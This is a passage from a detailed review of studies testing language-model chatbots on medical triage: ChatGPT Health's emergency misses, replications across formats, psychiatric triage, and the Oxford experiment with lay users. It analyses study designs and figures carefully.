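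The study left out cases in which the physicians' majority advice differed between the original and altered messages. These made up between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. Different physicians read the two versions, so much of this difference may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. A second panel reading the original messages would have shown how often doctors disagree when the wording stays the same.

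The models in this study also tended to recommend too much care, especially after the alterations. In one case, a patient with stomach pain suspected a spicy lunch. After small changes to the wording, such as "it seems I might have", all five models recommended a test or referral that they had not recommended before and that the physicians had not thought necessary. In another, a cancer patient's "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", and four models stopped recommending a visit. Irrelevant wording can evidently shift advice towards more care or less, so the shift towards less care in the 2025 study is not a general rule.

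### Correcting the message or instructing the model

Software can remove extra spaces and standardise capital letters without losing medical information. None of these studies tested whether cleaning up a message this way before the model reads it would restore the original advice. Removing hesitant or emotional wording is riskier, because the software might delete a medical clue.

Rewriting a whole case with AI can also change what its readers recommend. In the MedPerturb study, students who read AI summaries of simulated consultations recommended home care over 30% more often, and tests or referrals 20% less often, than those who read the original cases. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

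Instructions can make a model much less likely to accept false information. When Omar and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into each case, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it 65% of the time. Adding a single instruction reduced this to 7.67%. Supplying the correct answer had a smaller effect in trials by Ping and colleagues, lowering the rate of giving in to a challenge from 7.8% to 6.3%.

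*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion as fact, and it advises users to hedge. Hedging makes sense for a suspected diagnosis, but a patient who is sure that the pain peaked within a minute should say so plainly.

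## Recognising emergencies

Even when a patient clearly states a danger sign, the chatbot still has to give the right advice about urgency. Under-triage is more dangerous than over-triage, but sending everyone to hospital to avoid it would also do harm.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people with an awful headache, sending them all to an emergency department catches all 10 bleeds and makes 990 unnecessary referrals. Sending only those whose pain peaked within a minute catches nine bleeds and makes 50 unnecessary referrals. The first policy is better only if one missed bleed is worse than 940 unnecessary visits. A health service might accept those extra visits for headaches alone, but the same reasoning would apply to chest pain, fever and stomach ache. Fox News reports a doctor's warning that over-triage can overwhelm emergency departments and delay care for people who need it.

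The mix of cases in a test also affects how well a cautious model scores. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed to go to an emergency department immediately. A program that sent every patient there immediately would have scored 50%.

### The ChatGPT Health test

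Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. They collected 960 replies in total.

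Three physicians used published guidelines to set the reference answers and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled on one level of urgency for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The table covers the 30 vignettes that have a single correct answer.

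| Reference answer | Replies | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% in the bottom row is the source of the headline that ChatGPT Health misses 52% of emergencies. It represents 33 of 64 replies, and all 64 were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In response to a reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies, and the chatbot made no mistakes on them.

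| Emergency | Under-triage with objective data | Under-triage without |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six conditions, the chatbot missed 33 of 192, or about one in six, and 28 of those 33 misses were for asthma. Neither the one-in-six figure nor the 52% is an estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions. The textbook cases also date from 27 January, when OpenAI may have been running a different version.

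The effective sample is smaller still. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 variants seldom changed the reply, so the 960 replies were not 960 independent tests. The emergency rate is based on two imaginary patients, each described in two ways. It also leaves out 12 scenarios, such as a suspected clot in the leg, for which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the replies to those scenarios, 99.5% were acceptable.

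### Classic and evolving emergencies

The misses still show a consistent weakness. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with data, blood oxygen is 93–94%, the patient can exhale at only about 60% of the usual best rate, and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately.

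ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, citing as reassuring signs that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and was not straining the neck muscles. For ketoacidosis, five replies identified the condition as early or mild and gave the same advice, although guidelines treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. All five came from the version with laboratory results, and several replies described the normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring.

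Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish classic emergencies, whose findings are unmistakable, from evolving ones, in which the danger lies in how the illness will progress. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, makes the same distinction in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), describing the difficult cases as having an "element of time". This explanation fits the written replies well, but the test included only two evolving conditions, so the model may instead just be bad at asthma.

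### Minor complaints

Of the 128 replies about problems that a patient could safely watch at home, 83 recommended seeing a doctor. The chatbot made this error in 22 of the 64 replies where it had objective data and in 61 of the 64 where it did not. Most people at home have no laboratory results, so the second figure is closer to what they would experience. In one scenario, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of 32 replies were too urgent. Advising a routine appointment for that patient is a mild error, and many doctors would probably do the same without an examination.

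Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent none of the patients without an emergency to an emergency room. That can be true only of the patients who should have stayed at home. For patients who should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the only more urgent option was the emergency department, and 35 of 160 replies recommended it. Of those 35 replies, 22 were about a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The reference diagnosis was Bell's palsy, which is usually harmless but can look like a stroke, so the mistake was a cautious one.

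### Remarks from relatives, race and gender

When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, this affected the advice only in vignettes with two acceptable answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the advice differed from the reply to the basic version of the case in 8 of 240 replies without the remark and 32 of 240 with it. The published odds ratio of 11.7 is larger than this fourfold rise because it compares odds between variants of the same case. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 replies fell below the lowest acceptable level, so the remark mostly moved the advice from one acceptable answer to another.

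ChatGPT Health's advice on clear cases held steady when a relative made a reassuring remark, but such a remark can evidently make some other models miss a clear emergency. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original ketoacidosis prompts without laboratory results, it recommended the emergency department in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16.

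Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 replies about Black patients and 16 of 112 about white patients. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between Black and white patients runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds of under-triage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to about seven and a half times those for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated equal treatment.

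### The suicide-crisis banner

When ChatGPT detects a risk of suicide, it can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line in the United States. The banner appears below the model's reply and is separate from its advice about urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem with the banner in one scenario. It appeared with all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms, but with none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

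They then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts and collected 224 replies. The banner appeared in 41 replies, which came from only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

| Patient's thoughts | Scenarios | Replies with a banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 3 | 16 of 96 |
| Active, with no method in mind | 3 | 23 of 96 |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 1 | 2 of 32 |

In the published abstract, the researchers emphasise that the banner appeared more often for patients who had no method in mind. That comparison is weak, because a single scenario produced all 16 banners in the top row and another produced all 23 in the middle row. The researchers also found no systematic link between the banner and severity. There is stronger evidence that the banner was unpredictable and usually absent, which is already a problem for a safety feature. The advice about urgency was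 more reliable: on the psychiatric vignettes with a single correct answer, the chatbot under-triaged the patient in only 1 reply in 64.

### OpenAI's objection and the replication

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still improving the product before a wider release.

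The criticism that the chatbot could not ask questions is fair, and a reviewer had already complained that it was forced to answer with a letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so results with real patients would probably be worse. Neither argument settles how the chatbot would perform with real patients, because a patient may leave out the decisive symptom, but a chatbot that can ask questions may recover it.

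Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of format. In the first version of their paper, they argued that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability. They used 17 scenarios of their own, on which five models scored 63.6% with the examination-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages. The latest version adds an experiment on the original 60 vignettes, in which the models scored higher with the examination-style prompt than with natural messages. The researchers have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation fixes the triage failures, and now argue that both format and ability affect the measured results.

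The new experiment used six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For two of the four formats, a language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, and was meant to do so without adding or removing facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The last column shows under-triage on the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes on which the headline 52% figure was based.

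| Message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models scored highest when they read patients' wording and chose a lettered answer, so the wording alone did not lower their scores. Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 percentage points across the formats, but the share of emergencies that the models under-triaged ranged from 17% to 50%.

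### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

The 50% comes largely from how free-text advice fits the four-level scale. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body burns fat) immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible.

The scale has no level for "today". Two language models judged the replies and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. They usually chose the next level below the emergency department, "within 24–48 hours", which counts as under-triage. One judge found emergency advice in 3 of 12 replies and the other in 6 of 12. When the models that wrote the replies had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

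No free-text answer to the four emergency vignettes was rated less urgent than "within 24–48 hours". The physician who audited a sample of replies judged the two from these cases appropriate and safe. About 60% of all these models' free-text replies made going to hospital depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that ends after one message scores the reply before the patient can respond.

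Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does with it. A patient who has a glucose meter and follows the instructions will reach hospital quickly, but one who remembers only "get seen today" and books an evening appointment may lose hours. The replication measured what models write, and lay users do not always do what a chatbot recommends.

The results for the asthma vignette without objective data are harder to dismiss. The models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 replies with the original prompt, 2 of 12 when answering with one letter, and none when answering in free text to a prompt in the patient's wording, though the free-text replies did urge the patient to be seen within hours. The physician who audited the replies disagreed with the reference answer for asthma, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether a patient who can speak in full sentences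 after four inhaler doses must go to an emergency department.

### What the replication leaves open

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. It used only the basic variant of each vignette, without remarks from relatives or obstacles to care. ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency in its four replies to those same basic variants, so the fair comparison for the 17% is one in four. The 17% should not be compared with the 52%, which is based on a different set of prompts.

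The models wrote new replies for each format, so some of the difference between 21% and 50% may be a real change in what they recommended. The design cannot separate that from a change in scoring. The original format also required an explanation, which the letter-only format banned.

Format explains less of the original result than the 50% suggests. Of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, 15 came from the asthma vignette without objective data, on which the other six models also did badly. The other 18 came from vignettes with objective data. On the basic variants of those, all six models recommended the emergency department in every run with the same prompt and four letters, so the format is unlikely to be the main cause of the product's 18 misses. A weaker underlying model is a more plausible cause, because the log kept by Ramaswamy and colleagues lists GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, as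 the model behind the product. This is not certain, because the other six models might also have made errors on the remaining variants.

Instructions can also change the results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, up from 86.7% in the letter-only format, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, down from 81.7%. Each result comes from a single run, but developers can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

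### Where the format takes effect

A model might fail a multiple-choice question because the format changes how it processes the case, or because it processes the case correctly but picks the wrong letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models to distinguish between these explanations.

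They trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether the case was an emergency. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the classifier would rank the emergency higher at least 95% of the time, whichever format the model was about to answer in. Just before the model produced its letter, however, the information about urgency was weaker, the internal features that respond to medical content were inactive, and most of the activity concerned the answer format. This suggests that the models registered the urgency while reading and partly lost that information while choosing a letter.

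The effect of free text on accuracy differed between models. With messages in a patient's wording, it raised the score of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, by 16.7 points and lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. Rearranging the options in every possible order showed that the models were not simply favouring one letter.

These results do not prove that the choice of letter causes the errors, because a classifier can extract information that the model never uses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also cite an experiment on another small model, in which four attempts to correct such errors by altering its internal activity did not work reliably.

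### Psychiatric emergencies

Urgency is often harder to judge in psychiatry, where there may be no abnormal blood test to go by. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes covering problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. The four levels of urgency were routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours and immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each into a long message from the patient or someone close to them. Every message contained all the facts needed for triage.

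The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the misses were concentrated in nine vignettes and a few models. By the consensus of 50 practising clinicians, seven chatbots caught every emergency and Llama 4 Maverick caught 69.0%.

In all 23 misses, the chatbots recommended assessment within 24–48 hours, and their written reasons resemble those ChatGPT Health gave for the asthma patient. The chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating or could no longer stay safe, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. In one case, an elderly man with a head injury was wandering along a main road on a freezing night. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care in writing but chose the 24–48-hour level.

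The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of these errors, but they also did so in 95.6% of all their ratings, so their high confidence carried almost no information. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was no more useful. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for each vignette's difficulty.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent (over-triage), and the chatbots correctly classified only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. Clinicians disagreed more about the middle levels of urgency, so some of these errors reflect real ambiguity. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. GPT-5.4, for example, recognised every case that the clinicians agreed was an emergency but classified none of the clear one-week cases correctly.

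The trade-off can be changed, however. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted those thresholds separately for each chatbot, average accuracy on reworded messages rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. The reworded messages described the same 112 cases, so the adjustment may not work as well on new ones.

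The chatbots caught 96.2% of emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation in their own words, compared with 94.4% when they chose a level. Free text did not increase apparent misses here, likely because the messages were complete and the chatbots had few missing details to make their advice conditional on.

### Later tests and real patients

Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of OpenEvidence, a medical AI system for clinicians, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of the emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those with objective data, for an overall rate of 12.5%. ChatGPT Health missed 56% of the emergencies with objective data, so this is further evidence that the prompt was not the main reason for those misses.

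*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* has since tested newer general-purpose models on breathing problems, ChatGPT Health's weakest area in January. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged the case in 8% of its high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs in 88% of these answers, and Grok 4.1 in 68%. The under-triage rates are well below the 88% of asthma replies that ChatGPT Health got wrong, although the questions were different and the test did not use ChatGPT Health.

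*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for about 1,500 children with physicians' assessments. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians on 76.1% of the children, nurses on 53.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Both models are now old, and the figures show that human triage is not a perfect standard either. The children had already reached an emergency department, where staff decide who should be seen first, whereas a chatbot user at home has to decide whether to go at all.

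## Members of the public consulting a chatbot

People with symptoms at home decide what to tell a chatbot and what to do with its reply. The triage tests described so far used prepared messages, so they measured neither decision. The best evidence on both comes from the Oxford experiment that Breda and colleagues cite, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms in everyday life, caused by conditions ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism. In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the student with the sudden headache, a 20-year-old man gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario includes irrelevant details, so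 participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose the service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed unanimously on the reference answer. Participants also named every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice. Four more doctors had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list.

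The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

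| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

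On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models did worse on both.

Chatbot users were also worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives its success rate as 47%. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

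The groups did not differ significantly on dispositions. Across all four, 43.0% of responses were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about 5 percentage points between a chatbot and the control group. But it found no evidence that the chatbots helped people decide where to go, and participants who used them were less able to name a medical reason for their choice.

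### How the right condition was lost

Averaged over the three models in the table, a relevant condition came up in about 95 of 100 cases when the model read the whole scenario, but in only 69 of 100 conversations. Fewer than 35 of 100 participants then included one in their answers.

Bean and colleagues attribute the drop from 95 to 69 to information that users did not give the model. That is probably the main reason, but the tasks also differed. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while a participant might only have asked whether to see a doctor, which a model can answer sensibly without naming a disease.

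The drop from 69 to under 35 happened after the right condition had appeared on the participant's screen. A model got credit for mentioning the condition anywhere in the conversation, even if it gave more prominence to another one. If a chatbot told the student that she probably had a migraine but that a bleed was possible, and she wrote down only "migraine", only the model would count as successful.

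Participants had little success in picking out the models' better suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had chosen from the conversation at random.

Scoring errors can explain very little of the loss. The scoring software might reject an answer from a participant who understood the danger but used a misspelling or an everyday name. In a sample of 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand, the software wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

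### Thirty conversations read closely

The researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with gallstones, for example, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis.

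Doctors do not expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis. Conversation therefore provided most of the information needed for a diagnosis, but the doctor had to ask for it.

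The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). One model recommended calling part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

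Some users made good answers less likely by asking narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Two seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a fact to check the model's suggestions against it later. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, however, the participant steered the conversation back and reached the correct conclusion.

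In the best-known example, two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, notes how much the answer depended on the word "suddenly".

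However, the advice should depend on whether the headache came on suddenly, which NICE tells clinicians to establish. Only the participant who received the correct advice had said that it did. GPT-4o mistakenly reassured the other participant without asking about this. Its advice was also unsafe given the symptoms that participant had reported, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be meningitis.

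### Why MedQA and simulated users did not predict the results

Testing people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests without human participants would have revealed the same problems. For the first, they selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For every model and scenario, the model's score on these questions was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition with its help. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the score was also higher than the share who chose the right disposition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

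MedQA scores also did little to predict which scenarios participants would find difficult. Participants missed the right condition at two steps, telling the model the facts and using its reply, and examination questions include neither.

The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played the patient. It received the full scenario and the same two questions, and consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario.

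| | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated users did better and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Human users with the same model and scenario gave a mixture of answers.

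A simulation that overestimated people's accuracy could still be useful if it identified the scenarios they found difficult. To check this, the researchers calculated how much human accuracy rose with simulated accuracy across scenarios. For dispositions, the coefficients were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. With a coefficient of 0.33, people would be expected to score only about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated users scored 30 points higher. For naming conditions, all three coefficients were close to zero or slightly negative.

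The likely reason is that a language model makes an unusually capable patient. Even when instructed to act as if it had no medical knowledge, it has that knowledge, which can affect which symptoms it mentions and which suggestion it accepts. It also does not skim long replies. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so they vary less than people do in what they notice and how they write.

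The difference in accuracy between simulated and human users is well established, but the lack of correlation is less certain because each coefficient is based on only ten scenarios. For naming conditions with Command R+, the margin of error was ±0.51, so a moderate relationship is possible. Some of the MedQA scores are also imprecise, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned a bleed around the brain. Even allowing for these weaknesses, neither test is an adequate substitute for people, though a better simulation might be. Simulated patients in other studies, including the terse ones in Hx2Dx, need the same comparison with humans before anyone can say how realistic they are.

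### Objections to the experiment

All three models date from 2024. Newer ones are better at many medical tasks, and some are more likely to ask questions before they answer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. Participants failed to use correct suggestions the models had given them. More medical knowledge alone would not solve that problem, but stating the main recommendation more clearly might.

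Better models could do more to improve people's choice of care, because the disappointing result on dispositions comes partly from the models' own weakness at triage. The models in the experiment chose the right disposition in only 56.3% of cases, so participants who copied their answers would have gained only about 13 percentage points over the overall average of 43.0%. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than its users.

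Progress since then may not have been steady. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, on 45 vignettes with three levels of urgency. The most accurate model, o1-mini, reached 78%, and newer models showed no overall improvement. But no lay users took part, and later models have done well on other triage tests.

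Another objection is that the participants were not ill. They did not feel the pain or fear that might make a person with a real thunderclap headache try harder, and they could not answer questions that the scenario did not cover. But they were given a written description of their symptoms, including some that a real patient might not have noticed. The experiment could therefore make chatbots look either worse or better than they are in real use. Studies such as SymptomAI avoid this problem by having people describe their own symptoms.

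Short, incomplete conversations also occur outside the experiment. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, containing about 25,000 user messages. An average of just over two user messages per conversation leaves little room for a chatbot to ask questions and use the answers.

The participants received £2.25 each, so some probably did not try very hard. This may have lowered all the scores, but the control group received the same payment and was still better at naming conditions. Low effort could explain that difference only if it lowered the scores of chatbot users more, for example because a search result names a disease in its title while a chatbot's reply takes longer to read. Similar numbers of people (between 20 and 30) dropped out of each group after starting the task, so dropouts are unlikely to explain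 the difference.

The strongest objection to the headline figure is that a patient does not need to name a disease to get the right care. If the student goes to an emergency department because a chatbot told her to, she has benefited, even if she writes down nothing about a bleed. The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% is good evidence of how little medical information reached the participants' answers, but it does not measure harm. The disposition results are closer to what matters for a patient, and they show that chatbot users did about as well as the other participants.

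Sumant Ranji discusses the study together with the ChatGPT Health test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and concludes that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or triage. That is a reasonable precaution, particularly for possible emergencies. But the experiment does not show that people would choose better care without a chatbot, since the control group also chose the wrong disposition more than half the time.

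### Other experiments with lay users

An earlier German trial tested only what people do with advice, without having them converse with a chatbot. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people one of 27 vignettes written by real patients while they were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again.

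| Source of advice | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The researchers had obtained the advice in advance by entering the whole case, so no participant could leave out a symptom. ChatGPT's advice still did not help, but Ada's did, which shows that lay people can improve their decisions by reading software's advice, even in an online task that takes about four minutes and pays about half a euro.

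The trial does not show whether ChatGPT's advice was wrong or people failed to use it, though both are plausible. In a review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, so a person who follows a model's advice may gain little from it.

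Interviews with another 24 people, who thought aloud while using ChatGPT or Ada, suggest why useful advice can be hard to apply. Participants mostly relied on the software to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information or complained that the replies were generic, and participants also wanted to know how certain the advice was. They were more willing to accept recommendations that fitted what they already knew, so people whose first guess is wrong may be less likely to accept correct advice.

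A Chinese trial is the closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford experiment with a 2025 model. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 enrolled participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's page on the trial, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either DeepSeek or a search engine, and planned to compare their diagnoses and choices of care with their own first guesses and with the answers of the model alone and of doctors. This design would show whether people improved after using the model, which the Oxford experiment did not measure. The results do not appear to be public yet.

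No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model either. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) followed real users of the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot that follows a structured routine to prepare patients for an appointment against one given only minimal instructions. Since every group used a language model, the study can show which design works better but not whether either is better than a search engine.

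A new trial would also need a different kind of control group. In 2024, few search engines put an AI-written summary above their results. Someone who uses "whatever they would normally use" today may well read a language model's answer without opening a chatbot.

Having a chatbot ask questions before it answers is a promising way to get more of the relevant information from users. Google researchers report in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) that lay people valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Users may not know what to volunteer, but they seem willing to answer questions. Their answers would help a model reach the right conclusion, though users would still have to recognise it and act on it.

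### Whether lay readers can tell good advice from bad

In the Oxford experiment, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although the control group had been better at naming relevant conditions. Participants did not see the correct answers, so they may simply have found the conversation helpful.

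Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from a language model, whose answers were split into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' on most measures, including trustworthiness. The inaccurate AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors', though that difference could be due to chance.

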